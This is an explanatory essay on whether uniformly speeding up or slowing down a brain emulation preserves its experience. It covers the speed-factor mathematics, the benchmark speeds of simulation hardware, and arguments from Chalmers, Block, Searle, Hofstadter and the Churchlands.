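# Whether speeding up or slowing down an emulated brain preserves its experience

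## What it means to run an emulated brain faster or slower

A brain emulation is a detailed running model of a particular brain that reproduces the activity of its neurons step by step. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Philosophers, neuroscientists and futurists have discussed the idea for decades, partly because a good enough emulation of a person might think, remember and feel as that person does. Unlike a living brain, an emulation could be run at a speed its operators chose, such as ten times faster than the original brain or a thousand times slower. Philosophers disagree about what this would do to the emulated person's experience, if she has any.

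Suppose engineers copy a woman's brain and place the copy in an emulated kitchen, where she listens to a four-minute song on the radio. At the speed of her original brain, the song takes four minutes by the laboratory clock. The engineers then reset the emulation to its starting state and run it ten times faster, and the song takes 24 seconds. They reset it again and run it a thousand times slower than the original speed, and the song takes 66 hours and 40 minutes. In all three runs, the same emulated neurons fire in the same order, and at the end the emulated woman says she liked the song.

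Changing the speed of the emulation raises three separate questions. The first is whether the woman has any experience at all in the fast and slow runs, assuming she has some at ordinary speed. If she does, the second is whether its character is the same, so that the song sounds as brisk to her and the coffee tastes as strong. The third is whether the amount is the same, or whether she gets 24 seconds of listening in the fast run and almost three days in the slow one. The character could stay the same while the amount changes. Someone might hold that the slow run feels to her exactly as the original did but goes on for three days, which would matter a good deal to her welfare if she had a toothache. Someone else might hold that a brain process stretched a thousandfold carries no experience, in which case the second and third questions don't arise for the slow run.

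Engineers who work on emulation mostly leave aside questions about experience. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a long survey of the field, expressly excludes questions about consciousness. Philosophers have asked more about how detailed an emulation must be than about how fast it runs. Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* takes up a criterion from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's influential 2008 roadmap, which says that an emulation needs "a 1-to-1 model where all relevant properties of a system exist". Mandelbaum asks which properties are relevant, and worries that the wiring diagram may leave out neurochemistry that matters to the mind. Speed could also be a relevant property. It seems irrelevant under functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, but some theories of consciousness imply that it matters.

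### Two clocks and a ratio

Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, call a model a simulation if it matches the outputs of its target, and an emulation only if it does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none.

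That definition does not require a model to run at any particular speed. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven dimensions, including temporal resolution. Its most detailed grade calls for microseconds or better, measured in the brain's own time, so a model could meet it on a computer that took a week to simulate each microsecond.

So there are two clocks to keep apart. *Wall-clock time* is time as a clock beside the hardware measures it. *Emulated time* is time inside the model, as its own equations count it. The *speed factor*, $k$, is emulated time divided by wall-clock time:

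$$k = \frac{T_{\text{emulated}}}{T_{\text{wall}}}$$

At $k = 1$, the emulation runs at the speed of the original brain. At $k = 10$, ten emulated hours pass in one hour of laboratory time. At $k = 1/1000$, only 3.6 emulated seconds pass in that hour, and one emulated hour takes nearly six weeks. Computational neuroscientists usually quote the inverse of $k$. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) defines the "real-time factor" as wall-clock time divided by model time, so slower simulations have larger factors. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) uses the same ratio. A real-time factor of 20 corresponds to $k = 0.05$.

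An emulated brain also needs surroundings. Call the emulation *closed* if the surroundings are part of the model and run at the same speed, as the kitchen and the radio do. Call it *open* if the brain receives signals from the real world, through a microphone for example. In the closed kitchen the clock above the stove speeds up and slows down along with the woman, and she counts four minutes on it in every run. An open emulation at $k = 10$ that watched a real clock would need ten emulated minutes to see it mark off one, and would fall out of step with everything else in the room. (Engineers speak of a "closed loop" when a system acts on the real world and receives signals back. Such a system is open in the sense used here.)

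### Why the rescaled brain passes through the same states

Write the whole state of the brain at time $t$, meaning every voltage, every synaptic strength and whatever else the model tracks, as one long list of numbers $x(t)$. Suppose that a fixed rule $F$ determines how fast each number changes, given the present values of all of them:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x)$$

Now build a copy that starts in the same state, $x_k(0) = x(0)$, and in which everything changes $k$ times as fast:

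$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = kF(x_k)$$

The copy's history is the original's history at a different pace:

$$x_k(t) = x(kt)$$

By the chain rule, the rate of change of $x(kt)$ is $k$ times $F(x(kt))$, so $x(kt)$ obeys the copy's equation. It also starts in the same state as the copy. If $F$ is reasonably smooth, the equation has only one solution from that state, so the copy's history must be $x(kt)$. At $k = 10$, the copy reaches in a tenth of a second the state the original reaches in one second, and it passes through all the same states in the same order.

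Brains are more complicated than this equation, and each complication adds a condition. Signals take time to travel between neurons, so the rate of change may depend on an earlier state, $x(t-d)$. The copy then needs a delay of $d/k$. A brain also receives input, $u(t)$, and the copy must receive $u(kt)$, the same input at $k$ times the pace. A closed emulation does this automatically. An open one can do it with a recording, which engineers can play back faster or slower, but not with a live conversation. Random noise must be scaled by $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$, because a random walk spreads with the square root of time, and even then the two histories match only statistically. A digital computer can make them match exactly by using the same list of pseudo-random numbers in both runs.

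When these conditions hold, the change is a *uniform speed change*, meaning that every process in the system speeds up or slows down by the same factor $k$. On the wall clock, durations are divided by $k$ and rates are multiplied by $k$. At $k = 10$, a brain rhythm of 10 cycles per second becomes one of 100, and a neuron that fired five times a second fires fifty times. The order of events and the ratios of their durations stay the same, and events that coincided still coincide. For example, a note that lasted twice as long as the next one still does, and the rhythm goes through the same number of cycles during a song. Durations and rates measured by the emulated clock are therefore unchanged.

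The result shows that both runs go through the same states, but the copy moves through each one $k$ times as fast. If experience depends only on which states occur, in which order and with which causal relations, this difference doesn't affect it. If experience instead depends on the rate of some physical process, the difference could matter, and the algebra about $x(kt)$ doesn't rule that out.

### One neuron at ten times the speed

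A small example shows why the word "uniform" matters. It uses a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the type used in most of the largest brain simulations. Each input raises the neuron's voltage immediately. The increase then decays with a time constant of 20 ms, so about 37% of it is left after 20 ms. The neuron fires if its voltage reaches 15 mV above its resting level.

A neuron receives two inputs of 10 mV each and needs both to fire. Neuron A sends a signal at 0 ms along a fibre with a 10 ms delay, and neuron B sends one at 5 ms along a fibre with a 5 ms delay. Both signals arrive at 10 ms, the voltage reaches 20 mV, and the neuron fires. Engineers could speed up this emulation in two ways. They could run everything ten times faster, including the fibres, or they could speed up the neurons but leave the fibre delays at 10 ms and 5 ms.

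| | Original | Everything ×10 | Everything except delays ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time constant | 20 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| A's signal leaves, arrives | 0 ms, 10 ms | 0 ms, 1 ms | 0 ms, 10 ms |
| B's signal leaves, arrives | 5 ms, 10 ms | 0.5 ms, 1 ms | 0.5 ms, 5.5 ms |
| Gap between arrivals | none | none | 4.5 ms |
| Highest voltage reached | 20 mV | 20 mV | about 11 mV |
| Outcome | fires at 10 ms | fires at 1 ms | stays silent |

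In the faulty version, B's signal arrives 4.5 ms before A's. With a time constant of 2 ms, B's 10 mV decays to $10e^{-4.5/2}$, or about 1 mV, by the time A's signal arrives. A's signal raises the total to only about 11 mV, so the neuron does not fire, and nothing that depended on that spike happens. After enough such failures, the emulated woman no longer hears the same song.

The neuron reaches threshold only if at least 5 mV of the earlier input remains when the later one arrives. The earlier input decays from 10 mV to 5 mV in $\tau \ln 2$, where $\tau$ is the time constant, so the later input must arrive within 13.9 ms in the original and within 1.39 ms at $k = 10$. With fixed delays, the gap between arrivals is $5(1 - 1/k)$ ms, which exceeds this window once $k$ passes about 3.8. This neuron would therefore still fire under a modest non-uniform speed-up but not under a larger one.

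Slowing down disrupts this particular circuit less than speeding up does. At $k = 0.1$ with fixed delays, A's signal arrives at 10 ms and B's at 55 ms, but the time constant is now 200 ms, so the neuron still fires. It fires at 5.5 ms of emulated time instead of 10 ms, because the fibres now transmit too fast relative to the cells they connect. An early spike can disrupt later activity as much as a missing one, since other neurons also depend on signals arriving within certain time windows.

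The ratio of delay to time constant determines the outcome. For A's fibre, it is 0.5 in both the original and the uniform copy, but 5 when the engineers leave the delays unchanged. The faulty copy is therefore a different brain, with delays that are too long relative to its time constants, and its odd behaviour would not be evidence about how speed affects a mind. Arguments about speed need the uniform case, where only the speed has changed.

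### Slow steps and idle time

A digital computer solves $dx/dt = F(x)$ in discrete steps, calculating the state at one moment, then the state a small step later, and so on. If each step covers $h$ of emulated time and takes the machine $w$ of wall-clock time, the emulation runs at speed $k = h/w$. Senk and colleagues note that fixed-step simulations of spiking networks need an update at least every 0.1 ms of model time. With a 0.1 ms step, a computer must finish each update in 0.1 ms to run at $k = 1$, but can take 100 ms to run at $k = 1/1000$.

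Engineers can use the 100 ms in more than one way. They can slow the processor's clock, so that every elementary operation takes a thousand times longer and the calculation fills the whole interval. Or they can leave the processor at full speed, finish the update in 0.1 ms and let the machine sit idle for the remaining 99.9 ms. They could also run one emulated second without interruption and then switch everything off for 999 seconds. Averaged over the run, $k$ is 1/1000 in each case, and the sequence of calculated states is identical. But the slowed processor is physically active throughout, while in the other two cases the hardware does nothing relevant for 99.9% of the run. Only slowing the clock comes close to a uniform speed change in the machine itself, and a theory on which physical timing matters could treat it differently from running at full speed with pauses.

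Idle time also occurs in real simulations. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu et al., 2022) describes a model with as many neurons as a human brain, run on 14,012 graphics processors. The processors advance together, so the faster ones finish early and wait for the slowest. The running time also depends on what the model is doing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the same simulation ran between 65 and 118.8 times slower than real time, depending on whether its neurons fired at 7, 15 or 30 spikes per second on average. Higher firing rates slow the simulation because the processors have to exchange more messages.

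An emulated person on such a machine would have no fixed $k$. She would run faster by the wall clock while dozing than while running for a bus. The mathematics copes with this easily, since if $k$ varies over time the copy's state is still the original's state at another moment:

$$x_k(t) = x\!\left(\int_0^t k(s)\,ds\right)$$

When an emulation's speed varies, the order of events and their durations in emulated time stay the same, but the ratios between their wall-clock durations can change. For example, two songs of equal length could take the laboratory 20 and 35 minutes to run because neurons are busier during the second. Anyone who thinks the amount of experience depends on wall-clock time would have to say that the second song involves more of it.

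Digital simulators also separate emulated delays from physical ones. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that uses the delay on each connection as leeway in scheduling. It often sends a spike across the supercomputer's network well before the spike is due, and the receiving neuron's calculation uses it only at the correct step. The delays are counted in steps, 75.7 on average and up to 354, so they scale with the rest of the model however long signals take to travel through the cables. This protects a digital emulation against the failure of the silent neuron. It also means that the underlying physical events do not occur in the same order or with the same spacing as the neural events they represent, even at $k = 1$.

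Analogue hardware follows the equation more closely. In the BrainScaleS systems, developed at Heidelberg, each model neuron has its own electronic circuit, whose voltage rises and leaks as the neuron's would, but much faster. The circuit does not compute in steps that could be slowed down or separated by pauses. To change the speed uniformly, a designer has to scale every physical time constant and every delay by the same factor.

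### How fast brain simulations run today

The largest brain simulations run much slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer. The 86-billion-neuron model of Lu and colleagues ran 65 times slower at best. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier network of 1.86 billion neurons on the K computer needed about 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of brain time. A thousandfold slowdown is therefore within the range that supercomputers have already produced.

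The most detailed recent model of a mammal's cortex is of a mouse's. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a simulation of almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which follows signals along the branches of each cell. The release gives no speed. A blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), reports about 32 seconds of computing per second of brain activity, but this figure is second-hand and deserves some caution. In September 2026, Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They report about 2,900 seconds of computing but not how much brain time this covered, so $k$ is unknown for their run.

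For small models, simulation has overtaken biology in speed. Senk and colleagues review a decade of competition over one benchmark, a 2014 model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with roughly a hundred thousand neurons and a billion synapses. When the model appeared, one second of its activity took several minutes to compute. By 2019 a purpose-built machine called SpiNNaker ran it in real time, and by 2023 a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips ran it twenty times faster than real time.

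| Model | Hardware | Wall-clock seconds per second of brain time | $k$ | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, 68 billion neurons | K computer | 578 | 0.0017 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Human-scale brain, 86 billion neurons | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 118.8 | 0.015 to 0.008 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Mouse cortex, almost 10 million detailed neurons | Fugaku | about 32 | about 0.03 | *Simulation of How Brain Works* |
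| 1 mm² of cortex | SpiNNaker, 2018 | 20 | 0.05 | Senk and colleagues |
| 1 mm² of cortex | SpiNNaker, 2019 | 1 | 1 | Senk and colleagues |
| 1 mm² of cortex | one graphics card, 2023 | 0.272 | 3.7 | Senk and colleagues |
| 1 mm² of cortex | 35 reprogrammable chips, 2023 | 0.05 | 20 | Senk and colleagues |
| Reduced version of the same model | BrainScaleS, analogue | 0.0001 | 10,000 | Senk and colleagues |

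The SpiNNaker rows are a small real-life example of a uniform speed change. Its designers built the machine to run in real time, but in 2018 they had to run the model twenty times slower to get accurate results, because they had distributed the neurons poorly over its processors. A year later, with better software on the same chips, the model ran at $k = 1$. Senk and colleagues include a run in their comparison only if its spikes match reference data, so the same piece of model cortex has now produced acceptable activity at speeds that differ by a factor of 400. But the match is statistical, and they cite a study in which replacing all the varied synaptic strengths with their average left the correlation measures identical, so passing this test falls far short of showing that two runs went through the same states.

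The main obstacle to running faster is usually communication. At $k = 100$, each 0.1 ms step must finish in one microsecond of wall-clock time. A message takes about 5 microseconds to cross an older supercomputer network and about 0.5 to cross a modern one. Graphics processors have another limit. One popular simulator launches four small programs on the card at every step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The launches therefore take at least 10 microseconds per step, which caps the speed near $k = 10$ however fast the arithmetic is.

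Analogue chips avoid these limits but hold smaller networks. BrainScaleS reaches $k = 10{,}000$, but the full square millimetre does not yet fit on it. Its successor, BrainScaleS-2, runs neuron dynamics a thousand times faster than biology, according to *Sustainable operation of research infrastructure for novel computing* (2025). It can also take part in an open system. *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (2026) describes a network on the chip that locates sounds from the tiny difference in their arrival times at two sensors. Engineers like the speed for this task because, at $k = 1000$, half a millisecond in the world is half a second for the model neurons.

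Electronics would in principle allow far greater speed-ups. *Scales*, a chapter of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, compares nerve fibres, which carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, with circuit boards, where signals travel at about half the speed of light, or between one million and 300 million times faster. Hanson also reasons that real neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, so a parallel program that could compute one firing in 10,000 cycles of the fastest known circuits would be a million times faster. Both are estimates of what the components permit. Hanson allows that energy and cooling could lower the practical speed, and in the benchmark race, delays between components became the limit at $k$ of 10 to 100, for a patch of cortex smaller than a fingernail.

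None of these systems emulates a human brain, or comes close. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the human-scale runs as feasibility studies, which show that a supercomputer can handle the computation. The model of Feng and colleagues takes the density of wiring between regions from a brain scan and fills in the individual synapses at random, so they are not those of any particular person, and they never change afterwards. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who helped to lead the mouse project, told GeekWire that a successful run is evidence that the computation is feasible, but that biological realism would take far more experimental data and modelling.

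Nobody yet has the data needed to emulate a human brain. The largest piece imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and in the original release human proofreaders had corrected the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The data on flies are much more complete. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of the adult fruit fly's brain that uses the measured wiring of more than 127,000 neurons and agreed with 91% of 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. Even that model leaves out the direct electrical junctions between cells and any firing by neurons that receive no input.

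## The case that experience is preserved

The woman in the emulated kitchen gives the same verdict on the song at every speed because her emulated brain passes through the same states. According to the *preservation view*, a uniform speed change also leaves her experience exactly the same. Her reports can't settle whether the view is true, since the algebra guarantees them either way. The view needs a reason to think that the same states come with the same experience. The best-known reason comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote only a few sentences about speed.

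### Same organization, same experience

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have qualitatively identical experiences, whatever they are made of. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) He defines functional organization by a number of components, the possible states of each, and rules that fix how each component's state depends on inputs and on the previous states of all the components. The description is detailed enough if it determines what the system is able and disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons probably suffices. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, because a sleeping twin has the same organization as a waking one but not the same experiences.

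The rules in this definition determine which state follows which, but not how soon, so a brain running at a thousandth of its usual speed is still a functional duplicate. Chalmers treats it as one, since he discusses duplicates that are "much faster or slower than the original system". This fits a little awkwardly with his point about grain. A person whose brain ran a thousand times slower could not catch a ball, so her capacities would differ. In a closed emulation the ball slows down too, so an emulated person's capacities would stay the same.

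Chalmers means the principle as a claim about the laws of our world. He grants that one can coherently imagine a silicon duplicate with no experience, but argues that no such thing would actually occur. His first argument supposes that it does, and that surgeons replace his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same local job. The first brain in the series has rich experience and the last has none. Experience could vanish when a single neuron is swapped, but Chalmers thinks this would be a discontinuity unlike any in the known fundamental laws. If it didn't vanish suddenly, it would have to fade. He imagines Joe, a man halfway along the series, at a basketball game. Joe sees tepid pink where Chalmers would see bright red, and feels a mild twinge where Chalmers would have a throbbing headache. But Joe says and believes that the uniforms are bright and that his head is killing him. He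 reasons perfectly well, yet is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's qualia never faded.

A second argument concerns what the duplicate's experience is like, rather than whether it has any. Suppose the silicon duplicate sees blue where Chalmers sees red. If surgeons replace his brain with silicon a tenth at a time, two successive brains in the series must have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue. The surgeons then build a silicon version of the tenth that differs between those two brains and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup circuit with a switch. When someone flips the switch, the apple on his desk should turn from red to bluish for him. But the chips send the rest of his brain exactly the signals that the neurons would have sent, so he behaves as before and notices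 nothing, however often the switch flips. Chalmers thinks it "entirely implausible" that an attentive, rational person's experience could change this much without his being able to tell.

Chalmers saw that this argument does not directly cover differences in speed. A slow circuit cannot stand in for a fast one because its signals would arrive at the wrong times, which is also why the neuron with unscaled delays stayed silent. He therefore proposes speeding the slow duplicate up to normal speed before running the experiment. If the duplicate passes, the silicon makes no difference, and the only open question is whether the change of speed itself could invert qualia. He calls this possibility coherent but "quite arbitrary", given that nothing else could invert them. This is a judgment of plausibility, and it depends on the assumption that nobody has an independent reason to expect speed to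 matter.

Elsewhere in the paper, Chalmers relies on slow systems without remarking on it. He extends the fading argument from chips to tiny people, each doing the work of one neuron. The people gradually take over one another's tasks and keep written records, until one person does everything. Chalmers concludes that if the causal organization survives, the system still has experiences, even if that organization is now among marks on paper. If we use his figures of 10¹¹ neurons and an update every 0.1 ms of emulated time, and suppose that the last worker manages one update per second, one emulated second requires 10¹⁵ updates and takes about 32 million years. Unless the workers speed up as they take on more tasks, the systems in the series get slower and slower, and Chalmers sees no point at which experience would be in danger.

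### Switching speeds in the middle of a song

Chalmers's switch has a counterpart for speed, which is easier to build because nothing has to be replaced. Suppose the woman is back in her closed kitchen and the four-minute song starts. After each emulated second, the engineers switch the speed between $k = 1$ and $k = 0.001$. Half of the 240 emulated seconds take one second each by the laboratory clock and the other half take 16 minutes and 40 seconds each, so the song lasts about 33 hours and 22 minutes by that clock.

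1. At every point in the song, the emulated brain is in the same state as it would have been without the switching.
2. Her memories, judgments and reports are therefore the same, including her judgments about how the song sounds at that moment.
3. Suppose that speed nevertheless affects the character of her experience, so that the slow seconds sound duller. Her experience then changes 239 times in four emulated minutes, while she listens closely, and she never notices.
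4. A rational person who is paying attention can notice large changes in her own experience.
5. So speed does not make a large difference to the character of her experience.

The argument depends almost entirely on its fourth step, which is also Chalmers's premise. That step rules out what most people probably imagine about a slowed mind, that the woman would hear the song drag like a record played at the wrong speed. To find the song slow, she would need some part of her to run at a different pace from the rest, and in a uniform change no part does. One objection is that she might feel the drag but be unable to mention it. John Searle suggested something like this for the silicon brain, where the patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the system has no room for the extra belief. Every part of the brain is doing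 what it would have done anyway, so nothing in it could correspond to the patient's horror. The same reply works for the slowed woman, since I can't see what in her could correspond to impatience.

One advantage of speed-switching over Chalmers's version is that everything changes together, so no signal arrives at the wrong time. The drawback is that no part of the brain stays the same and could notice the change. Chalmers switches only a tenth of the brain, or a quarter at most, because if he switched half, a critic could say that the switch creates a new person, who would naturally notice no change. In the kitchen, the speed of the whole brain changes, but the hardware, program and data stay the same, and it would be odd to say that slowing down a processor replaces the person running on it. The change also affects whatever stores her memory of the second before, so a critic could say that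 in the slow seconds her memory of the fast ones turns dull too, and she has nothing to compare. But this only describes how she could fail to notice. Chalmers's objection still applies, because the critic's view implies that a sane, attentive person could be that far out of touch with her own experience.

Denying the argument has stranger consequences on real hardware. On a machine that slows down when the emulated neurons fire more often, an emulated person's speed would change throughout the day. If speed affected the character of experience, coffee might taste different to her depending on how many messages the processors had to exchange. Chalmers has a similar worry about ordinary brains, whose molecular details change constantly while their organization stays the same. If such details affected qualia, he points out, ours might be changing all the time.

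The argument is much weaker against someone who thinks that the slow seconds contain no experience. On that view, the woman hears 120 seconds of music and remembers 240. While the emulation is slow, she makes no mistake about her present experience, because she has none, and Chalmers concedes that a system could be completely misguided "when all is dark inside". While the emulation runs at ordinary speed, she is wrong only about the past. False memories of that kind are much less peculiar than Joe's errors, because anyone who thinks emulation is possible must already accept that a copy started a minute ago would remember a breakfast it never ate.

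Defenders of preservation can answer by imagining the speed lowered gradually. Ten halvings take $k$ from 1 to 1/1024. If experience is present at the start and absent at the end, it either disappears at one particular halving or fades along the way. If it fades, then at $k = 1/32$, for example, the woman has a faint impression of the song but judges it to be vivid, which puts her in Joe's position. The engineers could also switch back and forth between two neighbouring speeds at which her experience differs a lot, and she wouldn't notice that either. So the opponent has to accept either that she is wrong about her own experience at intermediate speeds or that experience stops at a sharp threshold. In the neuron-replacement case a threshold looks arbitrary, since there is no reason for experience to stop at 50% silicon instead of 25%. A threshold in speed might not be arbitrary if experience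 requires some physical process that lasts a fixed number of real milliseconds, whatever the emulation's speed.

The switching argument does little to rule out a difference in the *extent* of experience. Someone could accept all five steps and still think that every moment of the slow run has the same character as in the original, but that the slow seconds last a thousand times longer and so contain a thousand times as much listening. The woman judges the length of the song by the beat, by the clock above the stove and by her memory of it, and each of these gives four minutes. She is right, since four minutes of emulated time have passed. No one would expect her to notice how long the song took by a laboratory clock that she can't see. If she had a toothache instead, it could matter a great deal whether the extra hours add to her pain, and the switching argument doesn't help settle that.

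The argument also depends on leaving absolute rates out of the functional organization. If the rule for a neuron is "fire 10 ms after the signal leaves", in real milliseconds, then the slowed brain has a different organization and Chalmers's principle does not apply to it. Chalmers reasons similarly when he sets aside the possibility that silicon implants would slowly paralyse the patient, because the patient would no longer have the same organization. The ratio of a fibre's delay to a neuron's time constant belongs to the organization, as the silent neuron showed, but the absolute delay makes no difference to what any component does in a closed emulation. Absolute rates therefore have no function there, which is a good reason to leave them out, though it will not persuade someone who thinks that experience depends on more than function.

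### A computation has no clock

Another argument for preservation starts from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite set of internal states and a tape of symbols, which it reads and changes according to a fixed table. Its *configuration* at any point consists of its internal state, the contents of the tape and its position on the tape. A computation is the sequence of configurations that the table generates from the first one:

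$$C_0 \rightarrow C_1 \rightarrow C_2 \rightarrow \dots$$

An abstract model of a computation gives the order of its steps but not their durations, so fast and slow runs of an emulated brain carry out the same computation. If having a mind is a matter of carrying out the right computation, it seems to follow that both runs produce the same experience. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, drew this conclusion in a forum thread he started with *Sentience and clock speed* (2011). If the algorithm for happiness has 20 steps, he wrote, running them matters equally however quickly a machine does it. The Oxford philosopher Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), considers the argument poor because a model that leaves out time may simply be incomplete.

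If it works, this argument establishes more than speed-switching does, because it covers existence and extent as well as character. But it needs a strong premise, that the sequence determines everything about the experience. Someone could accept that the computation determines *which* experience occurs and still think that the physical run determines how long the experience lasts, much as a score determines which piece an orchestra plays but the performance determines how long it takes. Computationalism is usually stated as the claim that running the right program is enough for a mind, which is compatible with both views.

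An extreme case shows how much defenders of the argument must accept. Pruss (2024), on his philosophy blog, imagines a computation that takes no time. He uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of full and empty cells in which each cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its neighbours. Life can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Normally each generation replaces the last, but Pruss stacks the generations in space. The particles in each layer instantaneously cause those in the layer above, without end, and all the particles perish at once. The steps still have an order, and each still causes the next, but no time passes between them, so $k$ is in effect infinite.

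With the right bottom layer, the stack would carry out the computation of the woman's whole life. If durations are irrelevant to experience, it should then contain a lifetime of experience in a single instant. Defenders of preservation can accept this, or they can say that the steps must take some time, though any amount is enough. The second answer is consistent, since many claims are true at every finite speed but false at the limit. However, it gives up the simple version of the argument, on which the computation alone determines the experience. Nobody could build Pruss's stack, because it needs causes that act instantly across space, so the case tests the principle but has no bearing on any machine.

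One can also argue that experience is preserved without assuming that the mind is a computation. Two brains could undergo the same physical events, with the second running twice as fast as the first. Signals would travel along the second brain's fibres twice as fast, the intervals between its spikes would be half as long, and the chemistry at each synapse would finish in half the time. The first brain would hear a song in four minutes and the second in two. Any theory that explains experience by the kinds of events in a brain, their order and their causal connections implies that the two brains have the same experience, whether or not those events count as computations. Many people also find it hard to believe that the faster brain would hear only half as much of the song.

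Much depends on what counts as "the same physical events". A spike in the fast brain moves the same charge in half the time, so the electric current is twice as large. The voltages and the energy per spike are the same, but the brain uses twice the power. The two brains differ in every quantity that involves a rate and in no others. The example therefore has intuitive force against theories that give rates a role, but it would be circular to argue that the brains must have the same experience because they are physically the same, since that assumes rates don't matter. A biological brain of this kind is also hard to imagine, because chemistry sets the rates at which real ion channels and transmitter molecules work. Running all of them exactly twice as fast would require different molecules.

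### Slowness in the argument over machine minds

Philosophers took positions on slow minds in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly in passing, while arguing over whether a program could have a mind. Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, an extract from his paper "Troubles with Functionalism", imagines that the billion people of China agree to run a human mind for an hour. Each carries a two-way radio and performs one simple task, such as pressing a button when a certain letter appears on a satellite display, and together they control an artificial body. Block meant the example as an objection to functionalism, since it seems doubtful that the nation would feel anything.

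Block considers the objection that the system would be too slow for anyone to converse or play bridge with. He replies by imagining that we meet intelligent beings so slow that they look almost inanimate. In time-lapse films we see them talking to one another, and they are saying that they can make sense of us only by slowing their films down. Block concludes that treating time scale as important "seems crudely behavioristic", as if whether a being has a mind depended on whether we could keep up a conversation with it.

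Block's reply is a good one to the objection he had in view, because it shows that a failure to interact with us is no evidence against a mind. It gives less support to the claim that a slowed brain keeps its experience. Block asks only whether slow intelligent beings would be "contradictory or nonsensical", and experience could depend on timing even if they are neither. He also thinks there is real doubt about whether the China brain has experience, though he doesn't base that doubt on its speed.

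Searle took the same view of speed in the debate over his Chinese room. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and his answers satisfy Chinese speakers outside. Searle argues that neither the man nor anything else in the room understands Chinese, so running a program is not enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument as an attempt to refute functionalism. An obvious objection is that the man would take a very long time to produce each reply. In their answer to Searle, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland mention this objection and report that he thinks speed "strictly irrelevant", because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker.

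Searle doesn't think speeding up a machine is enough to give it a mind. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Daniel Dennett reported Searle's concession that a contraption of beer cans, suitably sped up and connected, could in principle control a human body as well as a brain does. Searle answered that it could still have no mental states at all. On his view, a system needs causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. He therefore doesn't support the idea that an emulation is conscious, but he evidently doesn't think its speed is the problem.

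Douglas Hofstadter made speed an explicit variable in his reflection on Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs*, published in *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology he edited with Dennett. He describes a generator of thought experiments with five knobs, which set the simulation's material, its level of detail, its physical size, the size and nature of the "demon" that carries it out, and the demon's speed. Searle's version is made of paper and symbols, works at the level of concepts, and fills a room, and its demon is a man who performs perhaps one operation every few seconds. Hofstadter suspects that this slowness explains much of the thought experiment's persuasiveness. He writes that it is very hard to identify with a simulated woman whose answers come once a century.

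Hofstadter then discusses a case from John Haugeland. A woman's neurons can no longer release their transmitters, but a tiny, immensely fast demon in her brain stimulates each synapse at the right moment. Searle accepts that she still understands, because her neurons have the right causal powers and only need help. Hofstadter changes only the size and speed. He enlarges the brain to the size of the Earth and has a human-sized demon do the work at a human pace. He thinks that if the woman understood before, she should still understand now.

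Of these early discussions, Hofstadter's comes closest to the question about emulations, because it starts with a brain that both sides agree has a mind and slows it down. He gives no reason why turning the speed knob should leave the mind intact, beyond inviting the reader to see that nothing important has changed. The case also bears more directly on understanding than on experience. A reader might agree that the Earth-sized brain still understands Chinese, because it would eventually answer any question correctly, but remain unsure whether it could feel a toothache.

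Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, answer Searle with a parody in which a man waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, moving magnets produce electromagnetic waves, and light consists of such waves, so the room should be full of light, but it is pitch-black. Someone in the 1860s might have taken this as a refutation of Maxwell, but the magnet's frequency is too low by a factor of about 10¹⁵. At one wave of the magnet per second, each electromagnetic wave would be about 300,000 kilometres long. Maxwell could reply that the room does contain light, but that it is too feeble for human eyes to see.

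The Churchlands use the parody to show that Searle trusts intuition too much, and they draw no conclusion from it about speed. It can be read as supporting either side of that question. On one reading it favours preservation, because the slow wave is the same kind of thing as light. An observer would deny this only because their eyes can't detect the wave, just as an impatient observer would deny that the Earth-sized brain is thinking. On another reading it shows that rate matters, because nobody can read by a magnet that someone waves at one cycle per second. The two sides disagree about whether experience is like the wave's electromagnetic nature, which slowing preserves, or like its usefulness for reading, which slowing removes.

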